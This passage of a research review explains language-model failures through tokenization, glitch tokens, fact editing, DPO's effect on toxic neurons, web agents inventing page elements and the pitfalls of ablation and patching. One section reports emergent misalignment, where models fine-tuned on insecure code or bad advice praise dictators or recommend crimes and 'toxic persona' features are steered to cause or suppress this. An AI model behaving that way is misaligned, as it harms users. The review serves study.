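Switching the grouping in a trained model doesn't show which format is best to train on. Singh and Strouse wanted to test this by training models of the same design on the same data with different number tokens, but they couldn't afford to. Others have since done so with small models. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models with single-digit tokens consistently did better than models with tokens of up to three digits. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen and the early Llama models use single digits, but newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have tokens for all numbers of up to three digits.

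Finer splitting isn't always better. In the 2025 experiments, a format that packs each whole number into one specially designed vector came close to perfect on comparisons and single calculations, but both ordinary formats beat it at computing averages, perhaps because they spread the work over several steps. The vector's special design also matters. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a model trained on six-digit additions with three-digit tokens learned features that track a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10, while a model that received most six-digit numbers as single ordinary tokens learned none of these features.

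In an experiment that split numbers differently in the input and the output, Baeumel and colleagues trained four-layer models on three-digit additions. They wrote the digits in reverse so that the models never had to predict carries in advance. The table gives the average accuracy of the five best checkpoints in each condition.

| Numbers in the input | Numbers in the output | Correct sums, % |
|---|---|---|
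| Single digits | Single digits | 100.0 |
| Single digits | Whole | 98.9 |
| Whole | Single digits | 98.6 |
| Whole | Whole | 85.3 |

Splitting numbers into digits in *either* the input or the output removed most of the errors, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that performance depends mainly on the output. Their evidence from training and from probes is stronger. Training followed a similar course whenever the output format was the same. The probes showed that models that wrote whole numbers encoded all three digits of the answer before writing it, whereas models that wrote single digits encoded little beyond the next one. The output format therefore seems to determine what a model computes at each step, but the input format still affects how accurate it can become.

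These differences can distort comparisons between models. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that 83 compared models with different number formats without mentioning the difference.

### Errors that single digits don't remove

A model with single-digit tokens still writes a sum from left to right, while carries travel from right to left. To write the first digit of 147 + 255, the model must know whether the tens column will produce a carry. The tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do. The units add up to 12, which brings the tens to 10, so the answer is 402 and its first digit is 4 rather than 3.

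*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) presents evidence that models look only one digit ahead to predict a carry. With random digits, that leaves the carry uncertain in 10% of columns when adding two numbers, 20% with three and 30% with four, because the carry from further right can be larger. This would explain why models with single-digit tokens, such as Mistral and Gemma, have trouble adding several numbers. Llama 3, which has three-digit tokens, showed the same one-digit limit, so this source of error doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

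Another explanation is that models never learn a general method of addition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested four models on problems with numbers small enough to be single tokens, which rules out misaligned groups. Using activation patching, they found that about 200 neurons per layer in the later feedforward blocks, 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce most correct answers. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of 158 and nearby numbers, and neurons that respond to other patterns narrow the choice.

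Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and ablation supports it as an account of how the models get sums right. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 points on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. The account is much weaker for errors. The problems the models got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones they got right, the opposite of what we would expect if the models failed because they lacked a suitable heuristic. The neurons did favor the correct answer slightly less on the problems the models got wrong, but that difference comes from 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers and doesn't explain why the neurons were less effective.

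The heuristics may also be more orderly than the name suggests. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for separate groups of neurons that handle units, tens and hundreds. They gave the model 347 + 231 (578) but replaced the activations of the "units" neurons with those from 261 + 512 (773). The model answered 573, with only the last digit changed. Such replacements changed the answer exactly as intended in 33% to 69% of additions in Llama 3 8B, depending on the digit, and in 15% to 34% in the 70-billion-parameter version. Together, the groups averaged 60% of the neurons in each feedforward block of the 8-billion-parameter model. Gemma 2, which splits numbers into single-digit tokens, had similar groups. The main experiments excluded sums with carries, which are the most likely source of error.

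The broad claim that the tokenizer explains arithmetic errors has been *refined*. Number format greatly affects accuracy on some sums, but models still have trouble with carries in every format. Whether the models' reliance on heuristics causes the remaining errors is *unresolved*.

### Glitch tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) discovered the second failure by accident. While clustering the embeddings of GPT models, they kept finding strange tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". ChatGPT couldn't repeat them. When asked to repeat the first, it answered "distribute", and for the second, "182". An older GPT-3 model sometimes responded to such requests with insults.

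They then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. It repeated all but a few thousand, and a second round with ChatGPT reduced these to 374. Of those, 241 were fragments that the model completed, such as "ysics", which it turned into "physics". The other 133 produced evasions or nonsense.

In *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, Rumbelow and Watkins offered a "possible, partial explanation" of glitch tokens. A developer builds the tokenizer from one collection of text and may train the model on another. A string common in the first collection gets its own token, but if it hardly occurs in the second, the model never learns what to do with it. Commenters on the post traced several tokens to the usernames of people on a Reddit forum where users count upward one number at a time. Some had posted tens of thousands of comments consisting of a single number.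 Their names would be frequent in raw Reddit data, but a filter for low-quality text would remove most occurrences before training. ChatGPT read one of the names as "182", which suggests that some of the comments got through the filter.

Tokens can also become rare without any change in the text, because a tokenizer keeps short tokens in its vocabulary after merging them into longer ones. The tokens " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan" are numbers 42,089 and 42,090 in the vocabulary. Once the longer one exists, the tokenizer uses it wherever it can, and the shorter one almost never appears. The list of glitch tokens also includes " practition", an ordinary piece of "practitioner", so the strangeness of the strings themselves can't be the cause.

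### Predicting glitch tokens from the weights

At first, researchers attributed glitch tokens to rarity in the training data only after seeing them misbehave, when it is usually possible to find a reason to call a token rare. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) made the explanation predictive by identifying likely glitch tokens from a model's weights before testing them.

This is possible because training leaves different traces on used and unused tokens. A token's row in the embedding table changes only when the token occurs in the input, so the row of an unused token stays near its random starting point or shrinks. The final matrix also has a row for each token. In the simplest form of training, each prediction changes the row of token v by

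change = η · (yᵥ − pᵥ) · h

where h is the vector that the matrix multiplies, pᵥ is the probability the model gave to v, yᵥ is 1 if v really came next and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. For a token that never occurs, yᵥ is always 0, so every step pushes its row away from h. All unused tokens receive nearly the same pushes, and their rows end up looking alike.

The right measure for detecting glitch tokens depends on the model's design. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and score output tokens, while GPT-J, which has the same vocabulary, uses separate matrices. Rumbelow and Watkins found that glitch tokens were unusually close to the average embedding in GPT-J but unusually far from it in the largest GPT-2 model, and they couldn't explain why the tokens clustered.

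Land and Bartolo ranked the tokens of many open models by such measures, then prompted each model to repeat the highest-ranked ones. They found tokens that failed this test across different model families and tokenizers. Because OLMo's training text is public, they could also check that model's ranking against how often each token occurred in it.

Predicting glitch tokens tested the original explanation on tokens that weren't chosen because they had already caused errors. Nobody had yet seen the tokens picked out by the ranking cause problems, and the models could have repeated them without trouble. The predictions also extended the explanation to models with other vocabularies and training text. However, they didn't involve an intervention. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one of them on extra text containing a few hundred predicted glitch tokens, and check whether that copy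 can repeat them.

The claim that models can't handle these tokens because they rarely saw them in training is nevertheless *confirmed*. The prediction held across many models, and the rival explanation, that the strings are just odd, doesn't fit cases like " practition". Researchers still haven't explained why a particular token produced an insult rather than an evasion. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within weeks of the discovery so that the known examples stopped working, but that fix, like other repairs, reveals little about the cause.

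### Just inside and just outside the vocabulary

Glitch tokens are an extreme case of a more general question, which is how having its own token affects the way a model treats a string. Comparing strings that have a token with strings that don't can't isolate this effect, because the strings also differ in frequency ("hello" is far more common than "appoggiatura"). Feeding a model "hello" in two pieces doesn't isolate it either if the model has only ever seen the word whole. The same objection applied to the experiments that gave single letters to models trained on longer tokens.

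Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, found a way around both problems. A tokenizer adds strings to its vocabulary one at a time, in an order that depends largely on frequency, and stops at a size its developer chose in advance. If the limit is 32,000, the string ranked 31,990th gets a token and the one ranked 32,010th doesn't, although the two are about equally common. Lesci and colleagues let the procedure run past the limit to see which strings would have come next. They then fitted

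Y = f(k) + ψ · W

where Y is the average log-probability that the trained model gives to a string's characters, k is the string's rank, f is a smooth trend, and W is 1 for strings inside the vocabulary and 0 for those outside. The trend absorbs gradual differences such as frequency. Any sudden jump at the limit, ψ, is the effect of having a token. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

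In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings just inside the limit, which have their own token, and −10.60 for strings just outside it, which are split in two. This jump of 2.88 means that a string with its own token received more than 17 times the probability. Single-token strings should have some advantage at the start of training, because the model gives every token the same probability and a two-token string's probability is the product of two of these. A perfectly trained model would show no jump. In these models, the jump fell sharply early in training and then slowly grew again.

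This is stronger evidence than a correlation because any other cause would also have to change suddenly at the limit. There is no reason to expect word frequency, length or meaning to do so at a round number chosen in advance. Lesci and colleagues found that the estimate was unstable with fewer than 500 strings around the limit but stable with at least 1,000 on each side. Fitting more flexible trends gave similar results. Unlike controlled retraining, the method needs only one trained model.

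The claim that a string's probability depends on whether it has its own token in the vocabulary is *confirmed* for English models of up to 850 million parameters. In the largest model, having a token raised a string's natural log-probability by about 1, making the string about 2.7 times as probable. The increase was only slightly smaller than in a model with 340 million parameters. The estimate is an average over strings near the vocabulary cutoff, so it doesn't give the effect for any single word. Unlike with glitch tokens, having its own token normally makes a string more probable, provided that the model has seen the token often enough to learn it.

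## False facts, toxic text and misaligned behavior traced to particular components

Some explanations trace a failure to a few layers, neurons or directions that the network acquired in training, rather than to a tokenizer or causal mask, which affects every prompt in the same way. Engineers like these explanations because they suggest where to make a repair.

### Where a model stores a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model stores a fact, which an engineer would want to know in order to correct a wrong one. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) with 1,000 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name rather than switching to another subject. This noise usually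 stops the model from answering correctly. They then restored one internal state from the clean run and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feedforward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that feedforward blocks in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and produce facts about it, which attention heads later copy to the end of the prompt.

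They tested this by editing one such block. Its second matrix, W, turns a pattern of neuron activations k into an output Wk. Their method, ROME, records the pattern k* that the subject produces and searches for an output v* that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris". It then replaces W with

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*) · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

where C summarizes the patterns that occur in Wikipedia text. Multiplying both sides by k* gives Ŵk* = v*, so the subject now triggers the new answer. Patterns unlike k* produce almost the same output as before.

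In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, editing made the new answer more probable than the old one in practically every case, and the same held for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects, whose facts should stay the same, the right answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of prompts, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits to the middle layers carried over to paraphrases best, which seemed to confirm the tracing results.

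But this agreement was between averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact in GPT-J. For each fact and layer, they measured what share of the lost probability returned when they restored five neighboring feedforward outputs, and what share of the possible rise in a false answer's probability an edit at that layer produced. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing tied to that layer. Across all the layers tested, tracing added almost nothing to how well the choice of layer alone predicted editing success.

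Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt, because inserting a false fact might be a poor test of where the true one is stored. Across four editing methods, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in editing success.

An edit can change a model's answer without changing the layers that produced the original one, because all layers add to the same residual stream. Suppose layers 16 to 20 favor "Seattle" over "Paris" by 5 logits, and an edit makes layer 6 favor "Paris" by 9. "Paris" now wins by 4, although the weights in layers 16 to 20 are unchanged. ROME searches for whatever output produces the new answer, so its success shows only that a block *can* determine the answer. Hase and colleagues offer this kind of overriding as a hypothesis, but they find it surprising that it works at so many layers,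 since later layers depend on suitable input from earlier ones.

The storage explanation is *refined*. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing revealed the role of early and middle feedforward blocks at the end of the subject's name, but tracing a particular fact does not show where to edit it. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact. That fits the ease of editing in those layers, but not the successful edits at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J's 28.

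### Toxic neurons

Developers often reduce toxic output by training a model on pairs of continuations, one preferred and one not. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method, raises the probability of the preferred continuation relative to the other while keeping the model close to its original version. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied what DPO changes inside GPT-2 Medium.

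They first trained a probe that recognized toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then selected the 128 neurons whose output vectors pointed most nearly in the probe's direction. The strongest of these promote swear words and insults. DPO cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The weights of these neurons barely changed, but their activations fell. A neuron activates when the residual stream vector points toward the neuron's key vector. Many tiny weight changes in earlier layers had moved the residual stream away from the toxic neurons' key vectors.

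Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic neurons and leaves the ability to produce toxic text intact. When they made the key vectors of seven toxic neurons ten times longer, the model's toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO. This shows that amplifying the neurons enough can still make the model toxic, but not how much of DPO's benefit came from reducing their activity.

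Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured that share, with Lee as a co-author. They took each model as it was before DPO, set its 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO, and left everything else alone. In GPT-2 Medium the score fell from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO itself lowered it to 0.210. The toxic neurons therefore accounted for 0.080 / 0.335, or 24%, of the effect. (The scores differ from those of the earlier study because Yang and colleagues used another toxicity detector.)

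| Model | Before DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | After DPO | Share due to toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

Yang and colleagues proposed the four groups in the table in place of the toxic neurons. They divided neurons by whether their output points toward or away from toxicity and whether their activation was positive or negative before DPO, and kept those whose contribution to toxicity fell. Patching all four groups comes close to or exceeds DPO's effect, which is less impressive given that the groups contain more than half of all feedforward neurons and leave out every neuron that DPO made more toxic.

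In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues used no information from the model after DPO. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, lowering those whose output pointed toward toxicity and raising those whose output pointed away from it. Toxicity fell at least as much as with DPO in all four models, though one measure of text quality also fell slightly. Very small changes to just over half the neurons are therefore enough to reduce toxicity as much as DPO does.

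The toxic-neuron explanation is *refined*. The toxic neurons themselves remain almost unchanged after DPO in all four models, as Lee and colleagues found in one. But reducing their activation explains only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity. The share is largest in the model on which the explanation was based.

### Broad misalignment after narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about topics unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented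 the same code as material for a security course.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) summarizes the leading explanation, which is that a model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, from its original training text. On this view, an assistant that inserts security holes is probably malicious or sarcastic in general, so training on answers that contain security holes strengthens a bad persona, which also shapes the model's answers to other questions.

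In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such a persona inside GPT-4o. They first showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car repair also causes broad misalignment. Reinforcement learning that rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers had the same effect. A reward is only a number and contains far less information than a written answer, so they suspected that training was drawing on something already in the model.

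To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned collection. Many features correspond to recognizable concepts. They compared GPT-4o's activations before and after harmful training and selected 1,000 of 2.1 million features by how much their activation had increased. They then steered the model with each selected feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations at every token.

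Ten features had especially strong effects, above all one the researchers named "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the harmfully trained versions. In both cases, the researchers kept the share of incoherent answers at or below 10%. Some of the o3-mini models also referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

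Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than half a percent after training on good advice. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a single feature, which normally activates on requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant, raised the rate to 62%. Subtracting a feature from misaligned versions of Gemma 2 9B reduced the rate to about 1%.

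Steering with random features from the list of those that had shifted most in training almost never caused misalignment, so steering in general isn't responsible. Yet only a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues had picked for their meaning caused it. The size of a feature's shift did not predict how well steering with it worked, much as tracing failed to predict the success of edits. The features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 also did not consistently suppress it. A direction that can produce the behavior may not be the one through which training produced it.

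Nadaf came closer to testing what happens during training. Nadaf had the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 read identical answers after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the same speaker as cautious. The differences in activations yielded a few directions that were largely the same across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions from the residual stream throughout harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the extracted directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

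This would be close to decisive if the model had still learned the narrow bad behavior, but it never learned to give bad advice, so it had nothing to generalize. The experiment shows that the directions are necessary for the training to work, but not that they are specifically what spreads the behavior to other subjects.

Another of Nadaf's results favors the persona account. Dividing a fixed amount of bad data among four subjects caused more broad misalignment than combining separately trained changes would. This makes sense if the model infers what kind of character it should play, because bad advice on several subjects is stronger evidence of a bad character. There is less reason to expect it if the broad misalignment is just a side effect of learning each narrow task.

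Vetter and colleagues also tested where the features come from. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model generated from the same content did. This is consistent with the persona account, since a story about a villain doesn't imply that the assistant is one. But the experiment changed both the format and the source of the wording, so it's unclear which mattered.

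The phenomenon also varies more than the first reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. Bad advice seems to be a stronger trigger than insecure code, as Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had noticed. In Nadaf's own training runs, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the same code in an educational setting. The comparison that first suggested that intent matters therefore failed to replicate in that model's answers.

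Two rival accounts question what the bad persona explains. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep different personas apart. It suggests testing this by training a model on harmful data while forcing it to preserve its usual questionnaire answers for each persona. If the assistant still became malicious, a shift between intact personas would be enough to explain the failure. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) explores whether the broad effect is ordinary generalization, made unsurprising by how the base model already represents the data.

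Steering persona features both increased and decreased emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and in open models from three families, so the claim that these features can control it is *confirmed*. Whether narrow training has broad effects because it strengthens a bad persona is *unresolved*. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has yet blocked the persona while preserving what the narrow training taught, and nobody has run the test that would distinguish this explanation from persona collapse.

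### Web agents that invent page elements

Researchers developed most of these methods on short prompts with a single correct continuation. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a web agent, a model that carries out a task on websites step by step and sees the result of each action. At every step, the agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to choose from a list of actions the current page allowed. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. In these cases, it typically tried to use a "Search" or "Find" element that the page didn't have.

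Probing and steering partly carried over to this setting. A probe could predict an invented action before the model had written anything, with an AUC of 0.80, meaning it scored a randomly chosen invented action above a randomly chosen valid one 80% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Steering along a probe's direction just as the model began to specify the element corrected 85% of invented actions and spoiled 7% of valid ones. But when Aghzal and colleagues changed the action list from the JSON data format to a numbered list, the same steering corrected only 58%, so the direction apparently depends partly on how the list is written.

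The search for responsible components was much less successful. Earlier researchers had attributed other kinds of invented answers to feedforward blocks overpowering the attention heads. Aghzal and colleagues therefore tried dozens of combinations of strengthening the heads and weakening the feedforward blocks. The best one tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved the feedforward outputs in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones.

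Patching had a more basic problem. It works best with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the name of a landmark, but two steps on real websites differ in the page, the task and the actions taken so far. The researchers tried to create matching pairs by removing the model's chosen valid action from the list, but the model then invented an action in only 38% of cases. By the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action just 28% of the time, so there was little left to compare.

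Causal tracing with noise showed that the action list matters. In cases where the model had invented a "Search" element, corrupting the list lowered the probability of "Search" to 0.33, compared with 0.67 when the task description was corrupted. This didn't reveal which feature of the list led the model to choose "Search". The relevant input also varied from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same element before and could copy its name from the record of its actions, so corrupting the list made little difference.

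It is still unclear why the web agent invents elements. An explanation developed for other invented answers accounts for less than a tenth of these elements in this model, and successful steering doesn't show what led the model to its choice. Researchers found a useful warning signal and a partial repair, but they have no account of the steps that produce the error comparable to the one for short factual prompts, where they could trace the answer to the subject's name and a range of layers.

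## Why ablation, patching and probing can mislead

Patching failed visibly with the web agent because the original and altered runs soon had too little in common to compare. It is worse when an experiment works, gives clear results and still supports the wrong explanation. Researchers have found several ways this can happen, mostly by testing their own methods on cases where they knew the answer.

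### Information that nothing uses

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values from it, and combines them into an output:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals the input x. A probe on the first unit would read x perfectly, but changing that unit doesn't affect the output because its output weight is zero. The signal reaches the output through the third unit.

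Trained models have plenty of room for information they don't use. In GPT-2 Small, each feedforward block has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix compresses their activations into 768 numbers before the block adds them to the residual stream. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of activation space therefore have no effect on later computation. A probe on the neurons can draw on these dimensions as easily as on the others.

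The usual control, a second probe trained on shuffled labels, doesn't catch this problem. On the toy network's first unit, the real probe would succeed and the control would fail, so the result would pass this check even though the unit is irrelevant.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of GPT-2 XL in which neurons whose activations closely tracked a concept could have little or no effect on predictions that depended on it.

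### The score depends on the ablation

Ablation tests whether a model uses a component, but the result depends on what replaces the missing activations. The best-studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which explains how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to". Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others pass on which name to avoid, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Researchers call a set of components that work together like this a circuit.

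To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three different names. In the full model, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56. With the circuit alone, the difference was 3.10, so the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the full model's difference that it reproduced, was 87%.

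Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with other choices that seem just as reasonable. When they ablated individual connections between components instead of whole heads, which arguably matches the original hypothesis best because it specified connections, the median score rose well above 100%. This means the circuit scored the right name further above the wrong one than the full model did. The score tended to fall when they replaced activations with those from a single other prompt instead of an average, and when they ablated at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit scored the wrong name higher.

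The score for how well a circuit matches the full model also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The original paper averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they computed the percentages first. They also found that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, a few of which had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

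Another circuit, which recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, shows the effect of the replacement value most clearly. When average activations replace those of the entire model, it is right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When the replacements come from an athlete in a different sport, it is right 0% of the time, because they bring in the wrong sport. The circuit also scored 0% with activations from the other athlete, but did far better with averages. The original work aimed only to locate where recall happens, so Miller and colleagues don't count the circuit's 0% score as a refutation.

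Miller and colleagues see the correct circuit as depending partly on the type of ablation used to define it. Setting activations to zero removes everything a component contributes, including information that is the same in every prompt, such as token positions. Swapping in activations from a similar prompt keeps that shared information. Miller and colleagues demonstrated the difference on tiny transformers compiled from known programs. Three automated search methods, all based on swapping, recovered the correct circuit perfectly when it was also defined by swapping. The methods had seemed to miss part of the circuit because other researchers had defined it by what the network needs when activations are set to zero.

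This is a reasonable defense of ablation, but it makes published scores hard to compare. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

### Components that cover for one another

An ablation can also make an important component look useless. Suppose component A normally adds 4 to the logit of the model's answer, and component B adds the same amount only when A is ablated. Ablating A then leaves the logit unchanged.

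| Ablated | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who ablates one component at a time will conclude that neither matters, although A does all the work in every ordinary run.

When *Interpretability in the Wild* removed all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The paper suggests this backup behavior may come from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so rewards backups. It also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case, the two logit differences ended up 3.09 apart, so the circuit was missing much of what the model could fall back on, despite its 87% faithfulness.

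McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, ablated one layer at a time, and measured how much each later layer then contributed to the logit of the model's original answer. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late feedforward blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer that contributes 4 logits appears to contribute only 1.2 when ablated.

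A fixed factor cannot correct for self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text and found that the amount of repair varied widely from one prediction to the next. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair, possibly 30%, comes from normalization rather than from a backup component. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a head whose output aligns with the rest of the network's shrinks the vector, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Zeroing a head can make this effect especially strong. Zeroing one head in the last layer of a small model sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been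 supporting that token.

Some apparent self-repair may also come from the way layers normally interact. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo some of what the previous layer wrote. This pattern emerges during pretraining, and the correction grows and shrinks with the preceding layer's output. If a layer adds 10 to a logit and the next one takes away 3, ablating the first layer removes both, and the measured loss is 7. This would look like self-repair even though no component had compensated for the ablation. It can't explain every case, because they didn't find the pattern in GPT-2, where the backup name movers were found.

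For explanations of failures, self-repair mostly creates false negatives. If an error persists after a researcher ablates the suspected component, that component may still have caused it in the intact model. Late feedforward blocks can also lead to false positives. Datta and colleagues attributed letter-counting errors to components near the output that suppress the correct count. But McGrath and colleagues saw late blocks suppress the leading answer on prompts the model could complete correctly, so some suppression near the output is normal. To attribute errors to suppression, researchers would have to show that it is stronger, or acts on different answers, when the model gets the count wrong.

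### Patching that creates a pathway

Patching a whole head or block replaces everything it holds, so researchers trying to locate a single piece of information often patch only one direction in the activations and leave the rest unchanged. The toy network shows how this can go wrong.

On x = 1, the network's hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Patching in the third unit's value from a run on x = 5 changes the output to 5, as it should. But patching along the direction that combines the first two units equally also changes the output to 5. The runs differ by 4 in the first unit and by 0 in the second, and the patch spreads this difference over both, adding 2 to each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), so the output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

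A patch can succeed completely on two units even though neither carries the signal in a normal run. Suppose the first unit distinguishes the two inputs but can't affect the output, while the second can affect the output but is zero in every normal run. Patching them together lets the difference in the first unit switch on the second, which opens a pathway that the network never uses.

Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 Small on the name task. They used optimization to search for directions that encode which of the two names comes first, once among the neurons of a feedforward block that the original circuit doesn't use and once in the residual stream. They then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. A score of 100% in the table means the patch erased the model's preference for the right name.

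| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference, % | Predictions that flipped, % |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feedforward block | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction, minus the part that can't affect the output | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| The whole feedforward block | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same direction, minus the part the name movers can't read | 127.5 | 63.1 |

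The direction in the feedforward block gets most of its effect from a part disconnected from the output. Patching the entire block, which includes that direction, makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues could find a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. The residual-stream direction holds up much better. Makelov and colleagues also showed that editing a fact with ROME is roughly equivalent to this kind of intervention, which may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing hadn't located them.

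Wu and colleagues, some of whom had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion". They applied the same test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The component (0, −0.4, 0.8) of that unit's direction has no effect on the output, since 2·(−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Without this component, the patch moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore removes 80% of the effect of a correct direction.

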